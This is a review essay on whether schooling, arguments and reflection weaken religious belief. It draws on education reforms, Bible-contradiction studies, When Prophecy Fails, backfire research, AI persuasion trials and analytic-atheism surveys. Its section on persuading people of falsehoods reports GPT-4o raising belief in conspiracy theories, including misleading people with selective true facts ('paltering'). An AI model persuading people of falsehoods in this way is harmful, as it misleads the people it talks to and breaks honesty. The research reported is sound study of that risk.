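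Following individuals over time controls for differences between them that never change, but not for all selection effects. Teenagers who go on to college may also be more likely to end up in stable jobs and marriages, which tend to keep people in church. College could therefore weaken faith somewhat even if the comparison doesn't show it. Still, college is unlikely to explain most of the religious decline among young adults, because those who didn't go declined more.

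These findings may differ from the Canadian ones because the students and their schooling were different. The Canadian students included 14-year-olds in 1961 who wanted to start work but had to stay in school, whereas undergraduates in 2000 had chosen their colleges and could join Bible study groups there.

### What an extra year of school changes

An extra year of school includes lessons in science and history, but also practice in reasoning, new classmates and time away from parents. Later it may bring a better job. Earlier research found that the Canadian laws had large effects on lifetime earnings. If people with secure incomes feel less need for religion, the laws could have made people less religious without anything they learned in class giving them a reason to doubt. The German city figures are some evidence against this explanation, since church attendance there fell as schooling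 grew but not as income grew.

Mocan and Pogorelova also found that the same European reforms made people less likely to believe in lucky charms or to consider horoscopes in daily life. Few schools spend much time refuting astrology, so the extra schooling seems to have changed something more general than people's knowledge of particular facts. They may have become more willing to ask for evidence. They may also have had safer and more predictable lives, in which luck seemed less important.

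The reform of German religious instruction let pupils avoid lessons partly meant to pass on a faith, and it led the churches' own teachers to spend less time on prayer and literal readings of the Bible. It introduced no arguments against God. The resulting religious decline resembles what happens in families that stop passing on their religion, so it is poor evidence that better-informed people believe less, although pupils who learned about other faiths for the first time did gain some information.

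The changes in evolution teaching left pupils with the same classmates and the same number of years in school, so they isolate the effect of information better than the other reforms do. But evolution is at most indirect evidence about whether God exists, and a pupil can learn it without meeting the main philosophical arguments on either side or the disputed history of her own church. Researchers can test the effect of such material more directly with randomized trials that present an argument to some people and not to others.

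Religious institutions may also respond to secular schooling. Arold and colleagues cite research on Indonesia by Samuel Bazzi, Masyhur Hilmy and Benjamin Marx, who found that Islamic schools reacted against the expansion of mass secular education in the 1970s and that religiosity rose as a result. A government that changes what its own schools teach therefore can't assume that religious families and schools will go on teaching as they did before.

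## Do arguments change minds? Evidence from experiments

In 1975 the psychologist C. Daniel Batson published an experiment on 50 high-school girls from the youth programme of a Presbyterian church in New Jersey. He asked them to declare in front of one another whether they believed Jesus was the Son of God. They then filled in a questionnaire about their faith, read an article Batson had made up, and filled in the questionnaire again. According to the article, scholars had found letters in which the writers of the New Testament admitted stealing Jesus's body and inventing the resurrection.

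Girls who had declared their belief and accepted the article as true believed more strongly afterward. Batson did not find this increase among girls who had declared no belief or who rejected the article. *Rational processing or rationalization?* (2012), a blog post by a critic of animal research, quotes his conclusion that anyone who confronts a committed believer may be "damned if he does and damned if he doesn't".

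If most believers reacted like this, learning more would often take people further from the truth whenever their faith was false. But the experiment is weak evidence that most do. Every girl read the same article, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed without it. Batson didn't randomly assign girls to accept the article, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. There can't have been many of them in a group of 50. They had just committed themselves in front of their friends, so backing down may have been embarrassing. Batson could hardly send them home believing a hoax, so the experiment can't show what they would have thought a month later. Nobody seems to have repeated it exactly.

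### Contradictions in the Bible

*Dogmatic Behavior Among Students* (Altemeyer, 2002) reports a later test that used real texts. Altemeyer surveyed 781 Canadian students and found 113 who said both that God chose every word of the Bible and that it contains no errors or inconsistencies. Of these, 31 came to a second session, where they read the four Gospel accounts of the resurrection side by side, followed by a paragraph listing points on which the accounts seem to disagree, such as who went to the tomb and how many angels were there.

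Seventeen of the 31 still said there were no inconsistencies. Their most common explanation was that the Gospel writers were like witnesses of a car accident, who see the same event from different positions. Others gave no explanation or wrote that you have to have faith. The other 14 accepted that the Bible we have contains mistakes. About half of them blamed copying and translation, and the rest thought the Gospel writers had got some details wrong, neither of which rules out the resurrection.

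Altemeyer calls the first group's answer "dogmatic denial", and they did score higher on his scale of dogmatism. But the comparison with witnesses works fairly well where one Gospel leaves out something that another includes, though it works badly where two conflict.

He then sent all 131 participants home with the texts to discuss with parents, friends or clergy. Most of the participants had never thought the Bible was perfect. A week later, almost everyone who reported back gave the same answer as before. But 8 of the 31 strict believers never handed in the sheet, compared with 5 of the other 100 students, even though they lost course credit for it. Some of those eight may have preferred not to think about it further.

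Frederickson and Winter (2023) ran a similar test in *Changing One's Mind*. Of the moderately conservative Christian students who had said that the Bible contains no inconsistencies, 92.5% changed that belief after reading the resurrection accounts, compared with 45% in Altemeyer's study. Altemeyer's believers may have been more devout, or the wording of his questions may have put them on the defensive. In both studies, the belief that changed was about the Bible, and many Christians who accept that it contains mistakes have no doubts about God.

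People who are surer of a belief find arguments against it less convincing. The undergraduate thesis *Self-Construal, Mood, Nationality, and Openness to Evidence against the Afterlife* (Simpson, 2018) found this among people who believed in life after death. Prompting some of them to think of themselves as fallible made no overall difference. The pattern may reflect bias, but it could also be reasonable, since someone with good evidence for a claim ought to suspect that a clever argument against it contains a mistake. Simpson measured only how people rated the arguments, so the thesis can't show whether anyone's belief changed.

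### What happened after a failed prophecy

*When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book, did much to popularize the idea that contrary evidence strengthens faith. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, told her followers that extraterrestrials had warned her of a great flood on December 21 and would rescue the group in flying saucers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

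Alcock's *Belief in the Face of Contrary Evidence* gives the account found in most textbooks. When no saucers came, Martin announced that God had spared the world because of the group's faith, and followers who had avoided publicity began to look for converts. Festinger explained their behaviour by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they have done. Having given up jobs and possessions, the followers could either admit that they had been foolish or persuade themselves and others that they had been right.

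Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues from newly unsealed archive files that much of this is false. The group had been seeking converts for months before December 21. One follower, the physician Charles Laughead, sent announcements to dozens of publications, and the researchers' notes describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to win over visiting teenagers. The group broke up soon after the flood failed to come. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prediction.

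The files also show that the psychologists influenced the group they were observing. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he played along. When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken walked out of the house, told Laughead that he was losing faith and asked for help. Laughead gave a speech about how he couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin, who had been in despair, then wrote the message saying that the group had saved the world.

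Kelly's evidence of interference is strong, because it comes from the researchers themselves. The evidence that the members lost their faith is more mixed. Kelly relies partly on their later silence about the prophecy, and police and court action also helped break up the group. Martin and Laughead went on believing in messages from outer space for years. They seem to have given up the prediction but kept the worldview behind it, much as Altemeyer's students stopped believing the Bible was free of error but still believed in the resurrection.

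Other groups have failed to behave as Festinger predicted. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group that lost members and conviction after a failed prediction, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, whose efforts to win converts declined after failed predictions of their own. Some scholars of new religions still hold that most groups survive such failures. Kelly replies that groups that survive are easier to find and study than groups that dissolved. Of five cases that one influential review counted as survivals, two had fallen apart immediately and a third had lost many of its members.

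A backfire effect occurs when a correction makes people believe a false claim more strongly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported one in 2010 among American conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. They chose issues on which backfire seemed most likely, but found no correction that reliably produced it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were unwelcome to their party.

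Batson's result therefore looks like an exception, if it was real at all. But the lack of a general backfire effect doesn't mean arguments change beliefs much, or that the changes last.

### Conversations with AI

An argument can succeed by changing someone's belief at the time, by changing it for months, by making it more accurate, or by changing how the person acts. These outcomes don't always occur together. A persuasive lie can change a belief without making it more accurate, and someone can accept an argument and go on living as before.

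The strongest evidence that arguments can change beliefs lastingly comes from research on conspiracy theories, which people often cite as beliefs that facts can't change. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the counterarguments were too general. For example, two people may believe that the US government planned the September 11 attacks, one because of how the towers fell and the other because of how the president reacted, so a leaflet about steel would not address the second person's reason.

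In one study, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. They rated its truth from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The AI tried to rebut the reasons given by a randomly chosen 60% of them. It discussed an unrelated topic with the others, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

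In the first of two experiments, belief fell by about 21% among people whose theory the AI had challenged, and by 1% in the other group. Just over a quarter of the first group ended up below 50 on the scale, so most still leaned towards believing. The effect was slightly smaller in the second experiment. The fall had not shrunk when the researchers contacted the first group again ten days and two months later.

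Later studies tried to find out which part of the conversation matters. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that had to persuade people without evidence did much worse than every other version. Neither telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds nor keeping its answers short made a detectable difference. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations worked equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The conversations also reduced poorly supported beliefs that had nothing to do with conspiracies.

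These results give some support to the view that information changes beliefs. They also bear on whether an honest AI could reach people in closed religious communities. Buck Shlegeris's critics expected that the AI could persuade these people if it ever got to talk to them, and people may change their minds even when they know that an AI wants to persuade them. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to the conversation, usually for money, whereas Shlegeris was mainly predicting that believers would avoid talking to the AI.

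Political opinions seem to slip back more than beliefs about conspiracies. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. A month later, participants in one experiment kept only 36% to 42% of the initial change in their opinions. Perhaps someone who learns why the Twin Towers fell remembers that fact, while someone who hears a good case for higher taxes soon hears a case against them. Whatever the reason, a large immediate change doesn't show where someone's views will settle.

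The conversations also don't necessarily make people better at judging evidence for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that they lowered belief in false claims but built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. Yudkowsky's formula involves people who both know more and think better, and an AI that supplies good counterarguments may give them knowledge without improving their thinking.

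### Persuading people of falsehoods

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether true claims have an advantage in persuasion. Each of 2,724 Americans chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for or against it.

The researchers ran the experiment three times. The first run used a version of the model stripped of nearly all its guardrails, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The second used the ordinary model, and the third added an instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments. A separate AI system checked the factual claims and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100.

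| Version of the model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | Accuracy of claims for the theory | Accuracy of claims against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Ordinary | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Told to be accurate | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 | 91 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them, and OpenAI's guardrails made little difference. One participant began 49% sure that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft and ended 99% sure. People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and the AI as more collaborative, when it argued for a theory than when it argued against one.

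The fact that an argument changed someone's mind is poor evidence that their new view is closer to the truth. An idealizing subjectivist who relied on a reflection procedure would need some reason to trust the material that went into it.

The third experiment offers one such reason. When the AI had to be accurate, it lost more than half of its power to promote conspiracy theories and almost none of its power to refute them. In about 15% of conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't. Often it began by supporting the theory, brought in accurate facts, and ended by arguing against it. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory was twice as likely as arguing for it to shift someone by 40 points or more, which is also some sign that truth has an advantage.

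But even the truthful AI made people believe the theories somewhat more, and false statements can't explain much of that. Costello and colleagues attribute it to "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead. For example, an AI can describe a real government cover-up and leave out the evidence that the alleged one never happened. A fully informed person couldn't be misled this way, because they would know the omitted facts. But a real course of reading can't include everything, so whoever chooses the reading can mislead people without saying anything false.

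Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was most persuasive when it filled the conversation with facts and evidence, but that the training methods and instructions that made it more persuasive also led it to make more false claims. Someone deciding what believers would conclude after talking to a very persuasive AI would therefore have to check whether what the AI told them was true.

A few participants in the 2024 study believed theories that were true, such as that the US government ran secret mind-control experiments under the name MK-Ultra. The AI didn't significantly reduce belief in these theories, even though it had instructions to argue against them. This is weak evidence because there were so few cases, but it suggests that participants weren't simply giving in to a confident AI.

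### Moral judgments and behaviour

Theories of idealized reflection are about values, but most of the AI studies are about facts or policies. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. For four of the acts, an AI then tried to change the participant's rating, and for four others, an AI talked about something else. The persuading AI argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

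In the scenes where the AI argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although only 26 people contributed to that result. Ratings of the other scenes hardly changed. Participants found the two AIs about equally convincing, which suggests they hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

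The design makes these numbers hard to interpret because the AI always argued in the direction the rating was likely to drift anyway. Unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next day, and unusually low ones tend to be higher, even without any argument. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The comparison scenes mixed high ratings with low ones, so drift in opposite directions would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out regression to the mean as the explanation. Choosing the direction of the argument at random would have avoided the problem.

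The study's title refers to moral values, but a person can become more lenient about one manager without caring less about fairness. For example, she may have decided that the relative deserved a second chance. Participants also made few consistent changes to how severely they wanted to punish the people in the scenes.

*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020) provides better evidence about whether moral arguments change minds. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned 1,332 students at an American university to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Students in the meat group read a philosopher's argument for vegetarianism, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video. Afterwards, 43% agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

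The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards the figure was 45% in the group that had studied meat and still 52% in the other. Because the data came from receipts, the students couldn't exaggerate to please their teachers. In a second study with 730 students, the researchers found a similar shift in opinion, and the students again bought less meat after the class.

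Such effects can last. In a trial at another American college, Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante found that students who heard one talk about how meat affects health and the climate bought less meat for the next three years.

These trials are the clearest evidence that argument can change conduct, but the change was modest, and skipping a burger is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a church. Most students also already accepted the argument's premise that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good reason, so they only had to apply a value they held. They were in roughly the position of Fred, who wanted the diamond all along and learned which box it was in. A believer who concludes that there is no God may have no such settled value to guide what they do next.

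In other cases people accept a correction and change little else. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood found during the 2016 election campaign that corrections of Donald Trump's claims made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but did not lower their opinion of him. The evidence about conduct in the AI research comes mostly from what people said they would do. Participants in the 2024 study became more willing to argue with or ignore people who believed the theory, but were not significantly less likely to say they would join a protest in support of it.

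### From conspiracy theories to a faith

Eight minutes with an AI can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory, and there are some grounds for inferring that a few hours could weaken belief in a religion. People build both into their picture of how the world works. Religious participants in the 2024 study were also not consistently harder to persuade, but they were discussing conspiracies rather than their faith, so this is only indirect evidence.

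However, the effect was weaker for theories that participants considered more important to their view of the world. Among those who gave the highest rating for importance, belief fell by only about 6 points more than in the comparison group, while the average difference was 12 to 17 points. Many devout people would say that nothing is more important to them than God. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also note that they didn't test members of groups organized around a conspiracy theory, and those people would have most resembled churchgoers.

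In *When Beliefs Yield* (2000), Cohen and colleagues suggest that a belief bound up with someone's identity may be harder to shift because giving it up would mean losing a source of self-respect, so people look harder for faults in the evidence against it. Their experiments support this, since people who first wrote about another value that mattered to them judged unwelcome evidence on capital punishment or abortion less harshly. If the same applies to religion, a believer's response to an argument would depend partly on how secure she felt when she heard it.

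Believers may also ask for different amounts of evidence on different subjects. In *Religiosity Predicts Evidentiary Standards*, participants read about an effect attributed to either a scientific or a religious cause, and said how many successful repetitions would convince them that the cause was real. Religious people were more willing to believe the religious claims, while non-religious people applied the same standard to both. An unbeliever may see this as a double standard, but a believer could answer that she already has reasons to think God acts in the world, and so needs less additional evidence in each case.

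A larger difference is in the available evidence. The AI could tell a conspiracy theorist how steel behaves in a fire, and a professional fact-checker who examined 128 of its claims rated all but one as true. There is no comparable set of agreed facts bearing on whether God exists. Since the conversations seem to depend on facts, they would probably work better on specific claims, such as how Joseph Smith produced the Book of Mormon, than on belief in God. Many former Latter-day Saints have rejected their church's account of its history while continuing to believe in God.

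The participants were also alone and anonymous. Someone who stops believing that the moon landing was a hoax might face some teasing. A Jehovah's Witness who came to doubt her faith in such a conversation would go home to a family that still believed, and she might attend a meeting of her congregation the same week. A follow-up two months later would measure the combined effect of the argument and those relationships.

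Randomized trials could settle some of this, but few researchers, if any, have randomly assigned people to hear a serious argument for or against God's existence, from a person or an AI, and then checked months later what they believed. Researchers have more often tried to change how people think. In one well-known experiment, prompting analytic thinking seemed to lower religious belief, but when Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues repeated it with 941 people, they found little or no effect (*Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, 2017).

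Such a trial would now be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit believers and unbelievers and assign each person to discuss the case for God, the case against, or something unrelated with an AI required to be accurate. A year later, they could ask participants about their belief, prayer, attendance at services, and what they had come to care about. If the believers who heard the case against God lost some faith, and the unbelievers who heard the case for God gained some, this would show that arguments affect belief, but not who was right.

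The harder problem is ethical. Altemeyer gave his students the telephone numbers of counsellors and the university chaplain when he had only asked them to compare four passages of the Bible. A trial that persuaded someone to give up their religion could end their marriage. Researchers would have to explain this risk beforehand, and many of the most devout people would then refuse to take part.

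## Do reflective and well-informed people lose religion more often?

Without such a trial, most of the evidence on careful thought and faith comes from comparing people who already differ. Some people habitually question their first thoughts, and a few have spent their careers studying the arguments about God. If thinking carefully and knowing the arguments tend to undermine faith, these people should have lost a religion more often than others.

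### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people first think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so

x + (x + 1) = 1.10,

and the ball costs 5 cents.

The economist Shane Frederick published this problem and two similar ones in 2005 as the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that feels right. Researchers usually count the correct answers, and sometimes also the tempting wrong ones. Frederick designed the test to measure how willing people are to check their first answer, but someone can also fail because of weak arithmetic, or succeed because they have seen the problems before. Even when it works as designed, the test measures only a small part of what Yudkowsky means by thinking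 better.

In 2012 three teams of psychologists reported that people who scored higher on the test were less religious on average. Psychologists call this pattern analytic atheism. One explanation is that people find belief in God intuitive, for example because they feel that events happen for a purpose, and that those who question their intuitions are more likely to question this belief.

In a study of 882 people, Amitai Shenhav, David Rand and Joshua Greene found that those who gave more of the tempting answers believed more strongly in God, and that their belief was more likely to have grown since childhood. The table in Pennycook, Ross and colleagues' *Correction* (2017) gives the correlations as 0.18 and 0.19. These are weak, since 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Pennycook, Ross and colleagues (2016) found a link of about the same strength in *Atheists and Agnostics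 Are More Reflective than Religious Believers*, which combined 31 studies with 15,078 participants.

Two of the 2012 teams also tried to change how people were thinking. In one experiment in *Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief* (Gervais and Norenzayan, 2012), 57 people looked at pictures of either Rodin's *The Thinker* or an ancient Greek statue of a discus thrower, then rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. The average rating was 41 among those who saw *The Thinker* and 62 among those who saw the discus thrower.

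Sanchez and colleagues failed to replicate this experiment. Their participants made a well-known mistake about dice as often as expected, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Sanchez and colleagues also cite a larger study in which looking at *The Thinker* did not improve scores on the reflection test. So the original experiment probably didn't make anyone more reflective, and its result was probably due to chance. Other researchers also failed to replicate the experiment in which Shenhav's team asked people to write about a time when intuition or careful reasoning had served them well.

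### Thirteen countries, then nineteen

Most participants in the early studies were North American. In *Analytic atheism*, Gervais, van Elk and colleagues (2018) tested 3,461 people in 13 countries. Each extra correct answer on a test of analytic thinking predicted a drop of less than 2 points in belief in God, on a scale from 0 to 100. The link was clear only in Australia, Singapore and the United States, and in Britain higher scorers seemed slightly more religious. Gervais had helped to make analytic atheism famous, but he and his colleagues concluded that a person's country would predict their belief better than how analytically they think.

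Later studies found the link more consistently. *Cross-cultural support for a link between analytic thinking and disbelief in God* (Stagnaro, Ross and colleagues, 2019) found that high scorers in both India and Britain believed in God less, so the British reversal was probably specific to the earlier sample. *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries* (Ghasemi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2025) used data on 7,771 university students and found an overall correlation of −0.13 between reflective thinking and belief. High scorers were not clearly more religious in any country, and each extra correct answer predicted belief nearly 4 points lower out of 100.

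Even where the link is reliable, other influences can be stronger. Ishii and Watanabe (2026), in *Analytic Atheism in Japan*, found this link in two samples totalling 2,766 people, but belief was more strongly related both to how much empathy people felt and to how far their parents had acted on their faith.

Gervais and his co-authors suggested that reflective people might question whatever their society takes for granted. If so, they would be less religious than their neighbours in a devout country and perhaps more religious in a secular one. A study of 16 countries by Michael Stagnaro and Gordon Pennycook, which Ghasemi and colleagues summarize, fits this badly. The three countries where it found no link between reflection and religiosity were Nigeria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, all very religious.

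A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'Big Gods' book club* argues that the link between analytic thinking and atheism may depend on culture, since medieval Europe, the Islamic world and classical Hinduism all produced elaborate traditions of reasoning about God. A reflective boy in thirteenth-century Paris who questioned his first thoughts about God could spend his life among people who had worked out replies. Had he been born there in 1990, he would have met different people and books, and might have reached different conclusions. A correlation found in one century therefore can't show what reflective people would conclude in another.

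### Four studies of people who left

A survey that finds fewer believers among reflective people can't show whether those people lost a faith or never had one. To distinguish the two, *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures* (Byrd, Stich and Sytsma, 2025) compared people's present religion with the one they grew up in, using four studies with more than 70,000 participants in total.

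The first study used answers that the researchers had collected between 2009 and 2018 from 65,873 people, 97% of them in the United States, through a Google advertisement offering a free personality test. Participants took Frederick's original test and rated from 1 to 5 how religious they were, in the sense of taking part in organized religion. People with more correct answers were slightly less religious, by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale for each standard deviation on the test (standardized coefficient β = −0.08). The coefficient was −0.06 after the researchers adjusted for age, education, politics, personality and other differences. The study didn't ask about childhood religion, and the test's three problems partly measure mathematical ability.

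The second study therefore used new problems, including one that needs almost no arithmetic: if you are running a race and pass the person in third place, what place are you in? The answer is third, but many people say second. The 251 American participants also reported the religion they grew up in and their current one. The odds of having lost a childhood religion were about 1.5 times as high for each extra correct answer and about a third lower for each tempting wrong answer. A quick repetition with 106 other Americans gave a larger estimate.

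For the third study, the researchers published their predictions in advance, recruited 741 people in the United States and Britain, and measured numerical skill separately. For the fourth, they recruited 5,086 people through another Google advertisement in 2023 and 2024. About a third lived in the Americas, a third in Europe and a quarter in Asia.

| Study | Participants | Odds of having lost a religion, per correct answer (95% range) | The same, allowing for other differences |
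|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 251 | × 1.55 (1.21 to 2.00) | × 1.48 (1.10 to 1.99) |
| Repetition of the second | 106 | – | × 1.95 (1.20 to 3.16) |
| Third | 741 | × 1.14 (0.99 to 1.31) | × 1.55 (1.05 to 2.27) |
| Fourth | 5,086 | × 1.33 (1.23 to 1.43) | × 1.59 (1.03 to 2.45) |

All the estimates are in the same direction, which is good evidence that people who do well on these problems are more likely to have left a religion. The size of the difference is less certain. In the third and fourth studies, the estimate rose but became much less precise when the researchers controlled for other differences.

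It is also unclear how much of this is due to reflection. In the last two studies, the researchers asked people who hadn't chosen the tempting answer whether they had considered it. On average, only about a quarter of the correct answers in the third study, and 30% in the fourth, came from people who had. The others may have seen the right answer at once. In the fourth study, when the researchers counted only correct answers from people who had considered the tempting one, the link with leaving religion was no longer statistically significant after they allowed for other differences.

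Byrd and colleagues suggest that people who left a religion may account for most of analytic atheism. When they excluded these people from the fourth study, they no longer found a link between test scores and religiosity among the remaining 4,108 participants. If they are right, people who were never religious are about as reflective as believers. But the link was already weak. After adjusting for other differences, it was −0.06 with the leavers included and −0.03 without them, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Excluding the leavers also removed many of the non-religious participants, which would make any link harder to detect.

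### Do reflective people also convert?

Byrd and colleagues conclude that reflection predicts leaving religion but not joining one. If reflective people were simply more willing to change their minds, they should also be more likely to take up a religion after a non-religious childhood. The second and third studies included only 9 and 20 people who had done so, too few to tell whether reflection predicted it. The fourth study included more, and test scores didn't predict conversion.

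Other research partly supports this. *The Negative Relationship between Reasoning and Religiosity Is Underpinned by a Bias* compared people who had left the religion of their family with people from non-religious families who had become religious. The leavers scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a set of mental tests. At that gap, a randomly chosen leaver would outscore a randomly chosen convert about 57 times in 100.

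Stagnaro and Pennycook, however, found that people whose religious beliefs had changed a great deal were more reflective than lifelong believers. This was true of both converts and leavers, although those who had become atheists scored highest. Converts can therefore score lower than leavers but higher than people who never changed. On this reading, reflection makes people more likely to revise the religion of their childhood, and more of these revisions lead away from religion because most people start out religious.

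### What the numbers mean for one person

If 40 of every 100 people in a group have lost their religion, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives odds of 1, which is 50 people in 100. An extra correct answer in that group would therefore be associated with a rise from 40% to 50%, not to 60% (1.5 times 40%).

In the fourth study, 978 of the 5,086 participants, or 19%, had left a childhood religion. From this and the figure of 1.33, one can work out roughly how many people with each score had done so:

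| Correct answers | Had lost a childhood religion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 28% |

Someone with a perfect score was about twice as likely to have left a religion as someone who got everything wrong. But most people at every score hadn't left one, including 72% of those with perfect scores, who either still had a religion or had never had one.

The link with present religiosity is even weaker. For two people picked at random from the first study, a guess that the higher scorer was less religious would be right about 52 or 53 times in 100.

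These participants were also an unusual group. More than 21,000 people began the fourth survey, but only 5,137 finished it. Half of those in the analysis were born in 2002 or later, so many may still leave a religion or return to one.

### When one person thinks harder

Reflective people could be less religious on average even if reflecting more had no effect on a particular believer's faith, or strengthened it. Similarly, skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners because they have years of practice, but anyone who tries to type faster than usual will make more mistakes.

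Byrd and colleagues give this warning about their first study, but they describe the later results as evidence about change within individuals. That description is only partly right, because they know that a person's religion changed but measured the person's thinking only once, usually after the change. Losing a religion might make someone more inclined to question what seems obvious. Or a child whose parents encouraged questions might grow up both good at puzzles and free to leave their religion.

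A better test is to make some people think more carefully and see whether their religious beliefs change. *New research challenges the idea that logical thinking diminishes religious belief* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Luz Acera Martini and Esteban Freidin in Argentina. In the first, with 455 students, they looked for an exercise that raises scores on the reflection test. Answering questions that invite common errors and then reading an explanation of each error raised scores, but unscrambling sentences about reasoning didn't. In the second experiment, they gave the successful training to some of 938 students and no task to the rest. The two groups' religious beliefs were the same afterwards, regardless of how sure the students were of their beliefs or whether they thought that science and religion conflict.

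But the training had only a small effect on thinking. Suppose it made the students a third of a standard deviation more reflective, and that the whole correlation of −0.18 between reflection and belief exists because reflection weakens faith. Their belief would then have fallen by 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little to detect reliably with 938 students. So the result is evidence against a large immediate effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one or one that builds over years.

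In *Reflection increases belief in God through self-questioning among non-believers* (2019), Yilmaz and Isler varied only how long people had to think. In their first experiment, 999 Americans rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. Some had to answer within five seconds, some had to reflect for 20 seconds first, and the rest had no time limit. The three groups' averages were almost identical, at about 61. But atheists and agnostics who had to reflect first averaged 15.1, compared with 8.7 for those who had to answer within five seconds.

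Yilmaz and Isler hadn't predicted this, so they ran a second experiment with 603 people. Each participant was asked whether God exists and answered in a hurry, on a five-point scale from "definitely does not exist" to "definitely exists", and then had 20 seconds to reconsider. Most people (78%) gave the same answer twice, while 13% moved towards belief and 8% away from it. Of the 51 people who first said that God definitely or probably doesn't exist and then changed their answer, 48 became less sure of their disbelief. About two-thirds of the believers who changed their answer also became less sure of their belief. Since changes were more common among non-believers, average belief rose slightly, from 3.55 to 3.61.

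The second experiment had no comparison group who answered twice without extra time, so some of the changed answers may be ordinary inconsistency. People who start at the end of a scale can also move in only one direction, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 28% of people who began at "definitely does not exist" changed their answer, compared with 8% of those at "definitely exists". Twenty seconds is also a very short time to think about God. It seems to have made a few people notice that they were less certain than they had first said, but nobody followed up to see whether the doubt lasted.

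The participants' reflection scores make the comparison with the typists exact. As in other studies, people who scored higher believed less in God. But when the same people had more time to think, their belief rose a little on average, the opposite of what the correlation alone would suggest.

An average can also hide differences in how people react. Suppose 100 believers become much more reflective, and 20 of them lose their faith, 10 become more devout and 70 stay as they were. A survey would correctly show that reflection reduced religious belief on average. But an idealizing subjectivist who wants to know what a particular Jehovah's Witness would believe after more reflection needs to know which group that Witness would be in. Earlier findings suggest that people do differ in this way, since reflective thinking predicted disbelief only among Americans whose parents had shown little religious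 commitment.

### Is it evidence about God?

Some people think analytic atheism counts against religion. People who do well on reflection tests also tend to reason better about logic, probability and physics, so perhaps they are more likely to be right about God too. Byrd and colleagues report that even some religious scholars who saw their results struggled to see how these could favour belief as much as disbelief.

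One reply is that some beliefs don't need reflection to support them. Most people believe that others have minds without working through an argument for it, and the philosopher Alvin Plantinga holds that belief in God can be reasonable in the same way. Another reply is that test scores are related to many things besides good judgment. Men score higher than women on average, but few people would conclude that men are right wherever the sexes disagree. A link this weak could hardly settle the matter anyway, since many of the highest scorers are believers. Being able to work out the price of a ball also has little to do with knowing the arguments about God, which some philosophers have studied for decades.

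### What philosophers believe

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers have run two large surveys of their profession, the PhilPapers surveys. The 2009 survey received answers from 931 members of leading philosophy departments. About 73% accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 15% accepted or leaned towards theism. In the larger 2020 survey, the figures were about 67% and 19%.

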